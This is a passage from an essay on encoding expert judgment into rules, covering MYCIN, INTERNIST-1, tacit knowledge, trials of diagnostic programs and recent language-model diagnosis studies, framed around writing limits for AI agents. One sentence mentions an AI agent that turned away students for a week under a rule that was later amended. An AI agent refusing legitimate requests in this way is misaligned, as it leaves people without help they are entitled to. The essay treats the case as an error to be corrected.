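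The rule's author could add an exception for fatal infections, but that would cover only the case somebody thought of. A physician who knows the reason for the rule can work out exceptions that nobody listed. Baum and colleagues want a normative agenda to preserve reasons for much the same purpose, and some AI developers now train models on the reasons for rules as well as the rules.

Clancey's second example is an outbreak of *Coccidioides*, an organism that can cause meningitis. People normally caught it by going to California's San Joaquin Valley. Then unusual winds carried it to the San Francisco Bay Area, and cases appeared there. A physician who understood how the infection spreads could make sense of these cases, but MYCIN could not have diagnosed them with its rules.

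Recording the reasons for a rule is hard. When Clancey's group asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, the physicians very often couldn't, or they answered so slowly and tentatively that they clearly weren't recalling conscious steps. Clancey's explanation is that the steps between evidence and conclusion rarely change from one patient to the next, so an experienced physician doesn't need to go through them. Explanations also have no natural stopping point. A full account of the tetracycline rule soon reaches the theory of chemical bonds, so someone has to decide how much of it a reader needs.

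### Strategy hidden in the order of the rules

MYCIN's rules also contained implicit strategy. One rule, which links alcoholism to certain causes of meningitis, checks that the patient is over 17 before checking for alcoholism, so the program doesn't ask about a small child's drinking. The knowledge that small children are rarely alcoholics appears only in the order of these two conditions. A programmer who swapped them would see no error, but the program would start asking whether small children are alcoholics.

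When several rules applied to the same goal, MYCIN tried them in the order people had entered them, so some of the order had no medical meaning. A student who wanted to know why the program considered one cause before another might be looking for a medical reason where there was none.

Clancey obtained much of the missing knowledge by pressing for it. One rule was a table that related five ranges of protein in the spinal fluid to four types of meningitis, with a certainty factor for almost every combination. The expert could summarise it by saying that a low value suggests a viral infection and a high one suggests bacteria, a fungus or tuberculosis. When asked to generalise further, the expert explained that infection of the membranes around the brain stimulates protein production. Clancey also wrote a program that explained MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis as steps in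 a single process, in which an organism enters the body, travels to the site of infection, multiplies and causes symptoms.

Clancey and Letsinger's *NEOMYCIN* describes a rebuilt knowledge base meant to make this structure and strategy explicit. Clancey reports that unravelling the old rules took many hours with the people who had written them, which was possible because they were still available. A physician new to the project would have had only the table of protein values to work from.

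### The builders' reply

MYCIN's builders answered this criticism. In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues point out that a consultation program "need not be a psychological model" of a human expert. It has to give good advice, and MYCIN did. Physicians who couldn't explain why a rule was right could still say what they would do, and that was enough to write the rule. *Major Lessons from This Work* adds that an expert can "decompile" a rule into its causal steps. The rule language can express those steps, so the difficulty lies in building and maintaining a larger set of rules.

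For ordinary patients this reply is convincing. A program that withholds tetracycline from a child with a mild infection gives the right advice whether or not it contains the reason. Clancey agreed that MYCIN performed well without reasons, and he did not want to replace its rules with causal theory. A physician who worked through the causes every time would be slow, and many causal steps, such as bacteria passing from the lungs into the blood, can't be observed. Physicians often infer the route from the diagnosis. In Clancey's account, causal knowledge helps with odd symptoms and with checking a finished diagnosis.

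The reply is weaker for unusual patients and for maintaining the rules. Over the years, the MYCIN group broadened the term "significance", which described an organism found in a culture, to cover both evidence of infection and the absence of contamination. The advice stayed correct, but people who later changed the rules that used the term could not be sure what it meant.

### What knowledge engineers counted as knowledge

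Whereas Clancey studied rules that had already been written, Forsythe observed and interviewed knowledge engineers at several academic laboratories as they worked. The project began inside the field, and her co-author on a 1989 paper, Bruce Buchanan, had been one of the leaders of the MYCIN work. That paper, *Knowledge acquisition for expert systems* (Forsythe and Buchanan, 1989), reported pitfalls in how engineers interviewed experts and in how they thought about knowledge.

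Roy's student essay on the history of computing, *Knowledge versus Knowledge Representation*, summarises Forsythe's contrast between engineers and social scientists. The engineers thought it obvious that knowledge was something an expert had and a novice lacked, stored in the expert's head and equally valid anywhere. They relied on interviews, which bring out only what a person is aware of knowing, and they tended to ignore common sense and social knowledge. Most projects questioned a single expert and treated the answers as representative of the field.

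Social scientists expect a gap between what people say they do and what they do, so they watch people at work as well as interview them. Suppose a physician tells an interviewer that she orders a blood culture whenever a patient's fever passes a certain point. An observer on the ward might notice that she also orders one when an experienced nurse seems worried. An engineer who had only the interview would write a rule about temperature. An engineer who did hear about the nurse might dismiss her worry as a local habit, although it could be the better clue. Forsythe connected such omissions with brittleness, the tendency of expert systems to fail suddenly. She argued that the builders' own unexamined assumptions contributed to these failures, which the builders saw as a technical problem.

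Roy objects that Forsythe's subjects may not have been representative of their field. They worked with software that accepted only formal rules, so they unsurprisingly described knowledge as formal rules. Others in AI were more careful. Randall Davis, who had built TEIRESIAS, and several colleagues described any representation of knowledge as a stand-in for the real thing that inevitably omits some of it.

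Other evidence supports Forsythe on the narrower point about interviews. *First generation expert systems* (1988), a review of elicitation methods, observed that builders often relied too heavily on textbooks and on experts' own accounts of how they solve problems. The criticism had reached textbooks by 2014, when Patel and Shortliffe's *Human-Intensive Techniques* included shadowing experts at work among the methods of elicitation.

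Fieldwork of this kind can show that an omission happened and how, which project histories seldom do because the people who wrote them shared the assumptions in question. But fieldwork can't show how much the omissions mattered. Forsythe had no matched pair of systems, one built from interviews and one from observation, whose advice she could compare. The few academic laboratories she studied may also differ from the companies that built expert systems for sale. Fieldwork involves a good deal of interpretation, too. AcaWiki's *Studying Those Who Study Us*, a summary of her collected papers, calls her an "unabashedly critical scholar" and notes that James Fleck published a reply to her account of the engineers and that she answered him.

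### Work that changed to suit the tool

In *Rationalizing Medical Work* (1997), Marc Berg studied decision tools in use in hospitals rather than in the laboratory, and found that staff changed their own work so that the tools could function. If that is common, a tool's success is poor evidence that its rules captured the judgment they were supposed to replace, because the people who enter its information may be supplying some of that judgment.

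MYCIN's questions show how this can happen. In one consultation that Clancey prints, the program prompts the physician to say whether the patient's clinical history is consistent with epiglottitis, a dangerous swelling in the throat, and whether the physician suspects recent alcoholism. No instrument can supply either answer. The physician has to examine the patient, decide which parts of a confusing history matter, and reduce them to YES or NO before MYCIN can apply its rules to them.

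Staff can't always adapt to a system's flaws. *Studying technology use as social practice* describes a commercial system that hospital staff used to enter orders for patients. Its developers had tested it extensively before release, but it failed during emergency admissions. Staff could not override restrictions that the designers had built in as safety features, even when a child's life was at stake. The designers had also overlooked the sequence in which several people had to act together. Entering an order took roughly ten times as long as writing or speaking it.

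The restrictions were judgments fixed in advance, with the same defect as the tetracycline rule. But here, even clinicians who knew why a restriction existed and could see that it should not apply had no way to lift it. This is one case, but it suggests that recording the reasons for a limit is of little use unless someone has the authority and means to act on them.

### The claim that some expertise can't be put into rules

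Everything Clancey recovered from MYCIN's authors had been unstated or hard to state. A stronger claim is that some expertise can't be stated at all. Arguments for it usually start from the philosopher Michael Polanyi's 1966 remark that "we know more than we can tell". Polanyi called such knowledge *tacit*. Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus used the idea to criticize AI, and Clancey cites them for the claim that a machine built only from verbal descriptions can't learn or act as flexibly as a person.

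*Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (Cheng, 2026) reviews this tradition. Hubert Dreyfus argued that skill exists in a continuous loop between body and surroundings, which no fixed set of rules can capture. What a person perceives changes what they do, which changes what they perceive next. The sociologist Harry Collins was more cautious about physical skill. He held that the physics of riding a bicycle can in principle be written down completely, but that this takes a lot of work and riders can't calculate fast enough to use the result. Clancey also draws on Collins to describe a different kind of expertise, which is knowing how a professional community invents, values and interprets its theories and policies.

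A failed interview can't show whether an expert's knowledge is impossible to put into words. The interviewer may have asked badly, or the expert may have needed more time and a better example. Definitions of tacit knowledge can hide this difficulty. *Appealing to Tacit Knowledge and Axiology to Enhance Medical Practice* reviews how medical papers use the term and finds that some define it as something that enters into a judgment but cannot be stated. Under that definition, any knowledge that someone manages to state was never tacit, so eliciting it could not count against the claim that tacit knowledge cannot be stated.

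Feigenbaum's school had both working programs and a general theory to support it. According to Clancey, knowledge engineers saw expert systems as a direct application of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's hypothesis that intelligence consists in manipulating symbols. If that is true, what an expert has not yet said takes the same symbolic form as what the expert has said. MYCIN's results support a modest version of this, because several hundred rules were enough to match specialists on a narrow problem. They don't show that adding rules would have covered everything a specialist does, such as recognising that an outbreak has broken the usual pattern.

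### Elicitation as building a model

Both sides of that dispute assume that knowledge is something inside the expert, and they disagree about whether a knowledge engineer can get it out. Clancey later rejected that assumption. In 1975 he had labelled his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows". *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (Clancey, 1993) suggests a more accurate label: "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know." It compares knowledge engineers under the old view to priests, who receive the word from above, add nothing to it, and pass it down to ordinary people as commandments.

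On the newer view, the expert and the engineer build a model together, and the model may contain ideas that neither had at the start. Clancey recalls that MYCIN's team had been creating new concepts and causal models, and so had been doing medical science without recognising it. *Evaluation of PROforma as a language for implementing medical guidelines* takes the same position on computerised guidelines, and argues that experts should be able to understand the model as well as engineers. The older view survives in *Biomedical Knowledge Integration*, which describes "expertise transfer" as the core of the accepted psychological basis for knowledge engineering.

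If a knowledge base is a model, its builders need to find out where it works and where it fails, not prove that it matches the contents of a physician's head. Clancey writes that if he had thought this way in 1975, he would have given MYCIN to medical students and challenged them to defeat it with new cases from the clinic. A justification then also records what was wrong with the previous version when people used it. The research leader whose agent turned away students could describe that week of refusals in a note beside the amended rule, so that a later editor would know what the amendment was meant to prevent.

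Clancey also found that making a rule more explicit can make it less robust. NEOMYCIN contained a general instruction to ask broad questions before narrow ones. A designer could replace it with the conditions that make this sensible, such as when the physician is in a hurry and the narrow finding is rare. The program would then need data on how rare every finding is and whether the physician is in a hurry. It would also stop asking broad questions in cases where they would help but the stated conditions didn't hold. An expert who leaves an instruction vague may therefore be allowing for cases that nobody has thought of yet.

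The model view and the tacit-knowledge argument therefore both imply that rules written beforehand will fall short in use. Menzies (1996) argued in *Assessing Responses to Situated Cognition* that if knowledge depends mostly on context, descriptions elicited before anyone has worked on the present problem are less useful than engineers had assumed, and reusing old ones may not save much labour. One practical response was ripple-down rules, a method in which an expert adds a rule only when the system has got a real case wrong.

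### The dispute since language models

Large language models have revived the argument that expertise can't be reduced to rules. Cheng argues by contradiction. If a set of human-readable rules described everything an LLM can do, it would amount to an expert system. But expert systems have proved weaker than LLMs, so the rules must leave out the part that makes LLMs more valuable.

Cheng's comparison with history is the weak point of the argument, because the expert systems of the 1980s contained only as many rules as a small group had time to write, and their failures don't show what a far larger set could do. An LLM is itself a program that carries out exact arithmetic, though nobody could follow its reasoning by reading that arithmetic. Cheng therefore has a good case that people can't write out an LLM's abilities in a form they could understand, but a much weaker case that no set of rules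 could capture those abilities, even in principle.

Cheng tries to supply that case with the story of Cook Ding, a butcher in the Chinese classic *Zhuangzi*. The best angle for his wrist depends on the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade has gone, which depends on the force of the last stroke and therefore on the previous angle. Cheng concludes, against Collins, that the obstacle is the continuous dependence of each variable on the others, not the number of variables. But engineers routinely describe variables of this kind with equations. Cheng also concedes that a thick enough manual could in theory cover every cut, which would make the butcher's skill impractical, rather than impossible, to write down. The butcher's task also has little in common with choosing an antibiotic from a list.

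Even if Cheng is right about skill, people can set limits on a skill they can't describe. A restaurant owner who doesn't know how Cook Ding cuts so well can still forbid him to serve spoiled meat. Experts who oversee an AI agent in advance mostly write such limits, so their task is easier than the one MYCIN's physicians had. It still isn't trivial, because the tetracycline rule was also a limit.

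Zou and Xu (2026), in *BC Protocol*, are more hopeful about getting experts to explain themselves. They argue that older elicitation methods were designed to produce if-then rules, whereas a language model can learn from ordinary speech. Their method pairs a domain expert with a knowledge engineer who knows little about the field but quickly challenges gaps in the reasoning. As they talk, the engineer asks what the expert would have decided if some detail had been different. The recording is then turned into written examples of reasoning for training a model. Zou and Xu report that an hour of talk yields 10 to 20 usable examples.

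To test the method on judgments about narrative fiction, one expert produced 20 examples through dialogue and wrote another 20 alone. Three language models then rated all 40 blind on five qualities. The dialogues averaged 4.80 for how natural the reasoning seemed, compared with 1.30 for the solo texts, and every dialogue scored above every solo text on this quality. The dialogues also did somewhat better on completeness and on how often alternatives were considered, but with so few examples those differences could be due to chance. The solo texts were denser in information.

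The large difference is in the quality we would expect a conversation to improve, since talk sounds more like thinking aloud than polished prose does. Zou and Xu held the conversations themselves, so another pair might do worse. They also chose a field that, as they acknowledge, often has no single correct answer. The price per example is low, but each example covers one judgment, while each of MYCIN's rules had to work alongside all the others on new patients.

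Zou and Xu assume that experts are no longer aware of their reasoning but can recover it if asked the right questions. Clancey's observations of physicians who couldn't justify their own rules suggest that experts may instead be constructing a plausible explanation on the spot. The text could read equally well in both cases, so a better test would be to give new cases to the expert and to a model trained on the dialogues, and compare their decisions.

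## What controlled evaluations found when encoded judgment was tested

Since the 1970s, researchers have directly tested whether rules can stand in for an expert by giving medical programs and experts the same new cases and comparing their decisions. On difficult cases, the better programs came close to practising physicians, and in one well-known trial MYCIN received higher ratings than specialists at the university that built it. But the scores depended a good deal on which cases the researchers included and who judged the answers.

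### MYCIN against infectious disease specialists

Antibiotic treatment has no simple standard of correctness. A prescription that covers the four most likely organisms is sound even if the laboratory later grows a rare fifth. Patients can die despite the best available treatment or recover despite a poor choice of drug. According to *The Problem of Evaluation*, another chapter from the MYCIN project, the group therefore counted the program as correct when it agreed with experts, even if both turned out to be wrong.

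In the group's first study, five Stanford specialists reviewed MYCIN's advice on 15 patients with blood infections and approved just under 75 percent of it. The group then refined the rules and recruited ten reviewers, half from other institutions. Approval was again about 75 percent, well short of the 90 percent the group wanted before letting clinicians use the program. The reviewers knew they were assessing a computer, and one objected that it had no adequate sense of how sick the patient was. Nobody had measured how often specialists approve of each other's prescriptions, so the group couldn't tell whether 75 percent was a poor score.

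*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) fixed both problems. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods chose ten patients with meningitis from a county hospital's records. All were hard to diagnose, and they included at least one case each of tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial meningitis. MYCIN, five Stanford faculty specialists, a research fellow in infectious diseases, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from written summaries of the cases. The treatment that the hospital had actually given made a tenth set of prescriptions.

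Eight specialists from other institutions, who had all published on meningitis, then judged the prescriptions. For each case, each judge wrote down a recommendation, then rated the ten prescriptions as equivalent to it, acceptable alternatives, or unacceptable. The prescriptions came in random order and in a standard format, and the judges didn't know that one of the prescribers was a program.

| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings out of 80 | Cases (of 10) with majority approval | Cases where the drugs missed a treatable organism |
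|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated faculty specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Physicians who treated the patients | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Lowest-rated faculty specialist | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

The five faculty specialists averaged 55.5 percent. MYCIN beat the best of them by two ratings out of 80, which is too small a lead to show that the program was better. The statistical test showed that the ten prescribers were not all equally good, but the student's low score could account for much of that. The results suggest that MYCIN prescribed about as well as Stanford's specialists on these ten patients.

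MYCIN also prescribed fewer drugs than the physicians who had treated the patients. The physicians too had covered every treatable organism, but in eight cases they gave two or three drugs, and in six of those, one drug or none would have been enough. Unnecessary antibiotics expose a patient to side effects and further infections.

In the three cases where MYCIN failed to win majority approval from the judges, it had prescribed penicillin alone. The drug would have worked, but at least half the judges wanted a broader choice or a second drug until the laboratory had identified the organism. They objected to the risk MYCIN's prescription accepted during the wait, which was more a matter of judgment about acceptable error than of facts about bacteria. A program can use correct medical facts and still recommend treatment that some experts consider too risky.

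### How far the judges agreed

Reed Letsinger, a graduate student in the MYCIN group, reanalysed the ratings in 1979. Two judges chosen at random would disagree about whether a prescription was acceptable roughly four times in ten. For 53 of the 100 prescriptions, fewer than two-thirds of the judges agreed on either approval or rejection. Neither a few odd cases nor differences in the judges' strictness explained the disagreement.

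Individual judges were inconsistent too. In 15 ratings, a judge rejected a prescription identical to their own recommendation, and in 22, a judge gave different ratings to the same treatment for the same patient. Letsinger suspected that some judges were reacting to differences in dose, which the instructions told them to ignore.

Letsinger also scored the judges against one another, treating each judge's own recommendation as another prescription for the other seven to rate. The judges averaged about 70 percent, and four of the eight scored higher than all ten prescribers, including MYCIN. The program had matched good specialists at one university, but the leading authorities on meningitis still did better by each other's standards.

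If experts in an AI agent's field disagree as much as these experts did, an agent that follows one expert's rubric perfectly will still often look wrong to another. A low score may then reflect the choice of judge, and testers can only tell whether it does by having the experts rate each other's work too.

Yu and colleagues called for further studies in a clinical setting, because their study left open whether physicians would accept the program and how it would affect patients. *Major Lessons from This Work* reports that the group had intended to test MYCIN on hospital wards but never did, and that it retired the infectious disease rules in 1978, the year before the meningitis results were published. A consultation required a lot of typing, and most clinicians would rather have phoned a specialist.

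### INTERNIST-1 on published hard cases

INTERNIST-1's evaluation had a firmer standard of correctness because pathologists had diagnosed most of the patients. In *INTERNIST-1*, Miller, Pople and Myers (1982) tested the program on cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s clinicopathological conferences, in which a physician reasons through a difficult case from Massachusetts General Hospital before a pathologist reveals the answer. The program received only the findings that the physician had.

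The group reviewed 42 cases from 1969, a year it had not used while developing the program, and kept the 19 whose major diagnoses were all in the knowledge base. Miller and colleagues had expected to reject about as many as the 23 they did. They estimated that the program covered 70 to 75 percent of the major diagnoses in internal medicine. For a case with three major diagnoses, the chance that the program covers all three is therefore at best 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or 42 percent.

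| 43 major diagnoses in 19 cases | INTERNIST-1 | Hospital clinicians | Case discussants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and definite | 17 | 23 | 29 |
| Correct but tentative | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Missed | 18 | 15 | 8 |
| Diseases named that the patient did not have | 11 | 13 | 13 |

INTERNIST-1 did nearly as well as the clinicians who had looked after the patients, and clearly worse than the discussants. For 11 of the 18 diagnoses it missed, the clinicians, the discussant or both had also failed. That is impressive for a program covering most of internal medicine, but the selection of cases favored it. Each of the 23 rejected cases included at least one major diagnosis that the program could not have made because it had no profile for the disease. Miller and colleagues report that the excluded diagnoses were no rarer or more complex than the ones they kept.

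They defended the exclusions as fair to the system. Van Ginneken (1999) replied in *Diagnostic Support* that a test must also be fair to the user. A physician with a puzzling patient can't check beforehand whether the disease is in the knowledge base, because the physician is consulting the program to find out what the disease is.

### Why INTERNIST-1 went wrong

Some errors were ordinary mistakes, such as a finding missing from a profile or an incorrect number, and a contributor could correct these one at a time. Other errors came from the way the program reasoned, and adding more profiles would not have removed them.

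INTERNIST-1 scored every candidate disease. A disease gained points for each of the patient's findings it could explain, from 1 for a nonspecific finding to 80 for one that occurs in no other disease. It lost points for findings it usually causes but the patient lacked, and for important findings it could not explain. When one disease led its competitors by at least 90 points, the program accepted it as a diagnosis, set aside every finding in that disease's profile, and began again with the rest. The program could not withdraw a diagnosis if contrary evidence appeared later.

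The most common fault, occurring six times, was attributing a finding to the wrong disease at this stage. One patient had hepatic encephalopathy, a brain disturbance caused by liver failure, and low blood potassium. Low potassium can help bring on the encephalopathy, so a physician would look for a separate cause. But the profile listed the disease's causes and effects together without marking which were which, so the program treated the low potassium as explained and did not search for another cause.

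Another patient had a swollen pancreas pressing on the stomach. INTERNIST-1 could record that something was compressing the stomach, but it contained no anatomical knowledge for determining whether the pressure came from the pancreas or the liver. It diagnosed a liver tumour when the patient had pancreatitis. The program also couldn't represent the order in which symptoms appeared, and it sometimes failed to register their severity.

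INTERNIST-1 also counted related evidence twice, much as MYCIN's certainty factors could. People with too much of the pigment bilirubin in their blood usually have it in their urine too, but the program added points for both findings, which favoured the most common explanation. Miller and colleagues proposed adding the bodily processes that connect diseases with findings, so that a disease could explain a finding only if the process linking them was present. Clancey found a similar gap in MYCIN's rules. Miller and colleagues also concluded that INTERNIST-1 was not yet reliable enough for clinical use.

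### Brittleness and the cholera patient

All the cases in these two evaluations fell within the domains the programs were designed for. *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1984) gives an example of what could happen at the edge of such a domain. If a user told MYCIN that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, the program recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die long before the course ended, because cholera causes massive diarrhoea and the urgent need is to replace the lost fluid.

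MYCIN had terms for bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection and drugs, but none for illness or death. Its vocabulary therefore could not express the relevant fact that cholera might kill the patient before the antibiotic had time to help. The problem was not a mistake in a rule about cholera, and correcting it would have required new concepts as well as new rules.

McCarthy calls expert systems brittle partly because they usually don't recognise their own limits. A failure does less damage when the user can see it. When a user entered the name of a bacterium that MYCIN lacked, such as the newly discovered cause of Legionnaires' disease, the program displayed "unrecognized response", so the user at least knew that it couldn't help. In the cholera case, however, it accepted the input and gave its usual sort of recommendation. It also once accepted McCarthy's entry of an amniotic fluid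 culture from a male patient.

McCarthy asked experts whether doctors could safely use MYCIN on their own computers. Some thought so, provided somebody kept the rules up to date. Others thought it was far from usable because it couldn't detect when a case was beyond its limits. McCarthy suspected that the second group underestimated doctors, since any physician would know that cholera patients need treatment for the diarrhoea and would look elsewhere for how to give it. In effect, that defence relies on the physician to supply the judgment missing from the rules.

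Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, describe the problem as typical of the most practical kind of expert system. Systems like MYCIN do well because they focus on one task and use ready-made tactics, but their knowledge bases often don't specify where that knowledge stops applying. A physician who received no warning from MYCIN could not tell whether the program had checked for a danger and ruled it out or had no way to check for it. Van Ginneken makes the same point about a disease missing from INTERNIST-1's list.

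Pride, one of the systems that Bobrow and colleagues describe, helped engineers at Xerox design the mechanisms that move paper through a copier. It checked each design against stored constraints, for example that one roller must be at least 1.2 times as wide as another, and tried stored advice when a design broke one. If the advice didn't produce an acceptable design, Pride prompted the engineer for guidance. This form of escalation works when somebody has written down the constraint that the design breaks. MYCIN could have escalated the cholera case only if its developers had thought of dehydration, and then they could have written a rule to treat it.

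### Four programs on the same cases

By the early 1990s, physicians could buy several programs that covered internal medicine. *Performance of Four Computer-Based Diagnostic Systems* (Berner, Webster and colleagues, 1994) tested DXplain, Iliad, Meditel and QMR, the successor to INTERNIST-1. Ten expert clinicians summarized 105 difficult cases based on real patients. The researchers entered each case into each program, using the vocabulary its developer supplied, and the program returned a ranked list of possible diagnoses.

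The correct diagnosis appeared on a program's list of suggested diagnoses in 52 to 71 percent of cases, depending on the program. No program was best on every measure. On average, only 19 to 37 percent of the suggested diagnoses were relevant to the case. However, each program suggested about two diagnoses per case that the experts had not thought of but considered relevant once they saw them.

These figures are a better guide to real use than INTERNIST-1's because the comparison did not exclude every case that a program couldn't handle. They are also why Berner and colleagues recommended the programs only for physicians who could pick out the useful suggestions and ignore the rest. A physician can easily skim past a dozen irrelevant diseases, but software that acted on each suggestion would order many pointless tests.

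### A program that did worse away from home

The surgeon Tim de Dombal and colleagues in Leeds, England, built a program that diagnosed the cause of acute abdominal pain using the records of earlier patients instead of experts' rules about which disease to suspect. It estimated from these records how common each disease was and how often each symptom accompanied it, then combined these frequencies using Bayes' theorem, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. In a 1972 trial on 304 patients, the program's diagnosis was right in 91.8 percent of cases, compared with 79.6 percent for the most senior clinician involved.

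Elsewhere the program seldom did as well. Part of the reason is that the probability of a diagnosis depends on how common each condition is at the hospital. Suppose a patient's symptoms are four times as likely with appendicitis as with a harmless stomach ache. At a hospital where the two conditions are equally common, the probability of appendicitis is 80 percent. Where harmless stomach aches are four times as common as appendicitis, it is only 50 percent. A program that uses one hospital's frequencies at another can therefore be badly wrong even though its calculations are correct.

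Musen, Shahar and Shortliffe, in a textbook chapter on clinical decision support, note that the system rarely matched its Leeds accuracy elsewhere, even after researchers adjusted the probabilities. They think the likeliest reason is that physicians with different training disagree about what counts as a finding such as rebound tenderness, which is pain that sharpens when the examiner's hand lifts from the abdomen. The Leeds records therefore reflected how Leeds surgeons examined patients, and installing the software elsewhere didn't transfer that method.

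The program could still help doctors elsewhere. Adams and colleagues published a British trial in 1986 that covered eight centres and more than 16,000 patients. The accuracy of doctors' initial diagnoses rose from 45.6 to 65.3 percent after the system was introduced. The doctors also began recording findings on structured forms and received feedback on their performance, so the improvement can't be attributed to the computer's advice alone.

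De Dombal's experience shows that systems that don't use if-then rules can be brittle too. An escalation threshold based on one office's records could fail in the same way at another office where urgent messages are more common or staff use the word "urgent" differently.

### Diagnosis by language models

*Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model for Clinical Diagnoses* (Feldman, Hoffer and colleagues, 2025) compared DXplain, which is still in use, with two general-purpose language models, ChatGPT and Gemini, on 36 cases. With laboratory results included, DXplain listed the correct diagnosis in 72 percent of cases, ChatGPT in 64 and Gemini in 58. Without those results, the figures were 56, 42 and 39 percent. With only 36 cases, the differences could be due to chance. Decades of encoding had kept DXplain competitive with the models of the time, but developers have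 since released much stronger ones.

Microsoft's MAI-DxO shows the progress stronger models have made. It coordinates several AI agents that act as a panel of physicians, questioning a simulated patient, ordering tests and debating possible diagnoses. In a 2025 test on 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, it diagnosed 85 percent correctly, compared with 19.9 percent for 21 physicians. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* points out that those physicians could not use the textbooks, search engines or colleagues they would consult in practice.

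The study that Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026 let physicians look things up. MAI-DxO was right in 83 percent of the journal's complex cases, and the physicians were right in 36 percent. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports 80 percent accuracy for the system and 47 percent for physicians on more ordinary emergency department cases. These results counter the objection that the system is good only at rare diseases.

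The physicians were all generalists. IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), from a Chinese technology news site, notes that hospitals usually refer such complex cases to specialists or multidisciplinary teams, and that the study included neither. The same report attributes much of the improvement to the underlying language models and some to Microsoft's coordinating software. The researchers tried models from several companies, and OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 did best. The system's diagnoses also cost less than the physicians'. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that the evaluation was a simulation and did not establish what would happen to patients. Microsoft plans a hospital study.

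INTERNIST-1's builders removed more than half the cases from the same journal's exercises before testing it, because it lacked the disease profiles those cases required. A language model doesn't need such profiles, so encoding domain knowledge is largely no longer a bottleneck.

These results have little bearing on whether experts can encode oversight. Diagnostic scores don't measure whether a system would stay within limits on the tests it may order without permission, or hand over a patient when a preset condition arises. A system could also name the right disease in 83 percent of cases without indicating which diagnoses were wrong. That indication would be more useful than a few extra points of accuracy to someone deciding when the system must stop and ask.

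### Advice to a physician who still decides

Like MYCIN, INTERNIST-1 and the four commercial programs only advised physicians. In *Common Sense Knowledge*, another part of the 1984 lecture, McCarthy observes that MYCIN had no information about the doctor it was advising. It therefore could not predict the effect of its advice. The trials of these programs also mostly left out the doctor and scored the advice on paper.

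Friedman and colleagues (1999), in *Enhancement of Clinicians' Diagnostic Reasoning by Computer-Based Consultation*, studied the physician and the program together. Between 1995 and 1998 they recruited 216 faculty physicians, residents and senior medical students, in equal numbers, at three academic medical centres. Each worked through nine difficult cases and listed possible diagnoses, first alone and then after consulting either Iliad or QMR.

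The correct diagnosis was on the participant's list in 39.5 percent of cases before the consultation and 45.4 percent afterwards. Students gained more than residents and faculty. The improvement was small, about one extra correct diagnosis for every 17 consultations, and everyone in this laboratory exercise had to use the program. In practice, a busy physician who felt sure of a diagnosis might never have opened it.

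A program can help a physician only if it suggests the right diagnosis and the physician recognises it. The final list of diagnoses therefore reflects both the program's knowledge and the physician's judgment, so a good joint result is no evidence that the program could manage alone. The program's knowledge may also be better than a modest result suggests, because physicians may have passed over correct suggestions.

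The Stanford group later tried reversing the order in ONCOCIN, its cancer treatment system. In one experimental version, the physician entered a treatment plan first, and the program interrupted only if it rated the plan significantly worse than its own. This reduced unwanted consultations, but the physician still made the final decision.

The same safeguard applied to MYCIN, despite its high score. The judges in the meningitis trial rated its prescription unacceptable 28 times out of 80. A treating physician who shared their objections could have ignored the advice and prescribed something else. A program connected directly to the hospital pharmacy would have sent the same prescriptions as orders. None of these trials measured what would then have happened to the patients.

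## What happened to medical rule bases in use

The trials of MYCIN and INTERNIST-1 each tested one version of a program on one set of cases, but a hospital that relies on encoded judgment has to keep it correct for years as medicine changes and technicians replace the computer systems around it. Much of the encoded judgment that reached daily practice was clinical decision support, in which short rules in a hospital's record system display an alert, for example when a patient on a certain drug is due for a blood test. Clinicians can dismiss an alert they disagree with, but they have no such check when a rule fails to display an alert it should have.

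### How fast the medical content changed

The Pittsburgh group maintained the knowledge base of INTERNIST-1 and QMR for several decades. From that experience, Miller estimates that the known findings of a typical disease change by about 1 to 3 percent a year. He puts the half-life of a list of drugs and preferred therapies at a few years, compared with decades or centuries for the findings that an untreated disease produces. With a half-life of four years, three quarters of a list of best treatments would be out of date after eight years. MYCIN's rules for choosing antibiotics were the kind of knowledge that goes out of date this quickly.

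Even the slow-ageing disease profiles needed attention almost every day. When the program misdiagnosed a patient whose disease a biopsy or autopsy had confirmed, Jack Myers usually looked for the gap in the knowledge base that had caused the error. He filled it only if published studies supported the change, so that nobody could tune a profile to fit one test case. The group stored about 2,000 test cases over two decades and reran the textbook examples every two to three years. It also reviewed the literature on each disease every five to ten years, or sooner after a major discovery. Legionnaires' disease entered the knowledge base soon after its discovery in 1976, when only isolated case reports existed. Myers reviewed the profile from scratch in 1980, after physicians had published larger series of patients.

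Giuse, Giuse and Miller (1995) measured the effect of such work in *Evaluation of Long-Term Maintenance of a Large Medical Knowledge Base*. Five physicians who had not helped build QMR updated a total of 15 disease profiles, and a review group corrected their submissions. The final versions differed from the old ones in 16 percent of entries. At Miller's rate of 1 to 3 percent a year, that much change would take roughly 5 to 16 years.

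Profiles varied widely around the average, and in one of them the update affected 95 percent of the entries. Laboratory findings changed much more often than symptoms or physical examination results. The physicians most often changed the number for how frequently a finding occurs, or added a new finding. Their main reason was new evidence in the medical literature, but some of the articles they cited dated back to 1944, so a few changes may have corrected old omissions. Fifteen profiles are a small sample, but the variation suggests that reviews on a fixed schedule would come too late for some diseases and waste effort on others.

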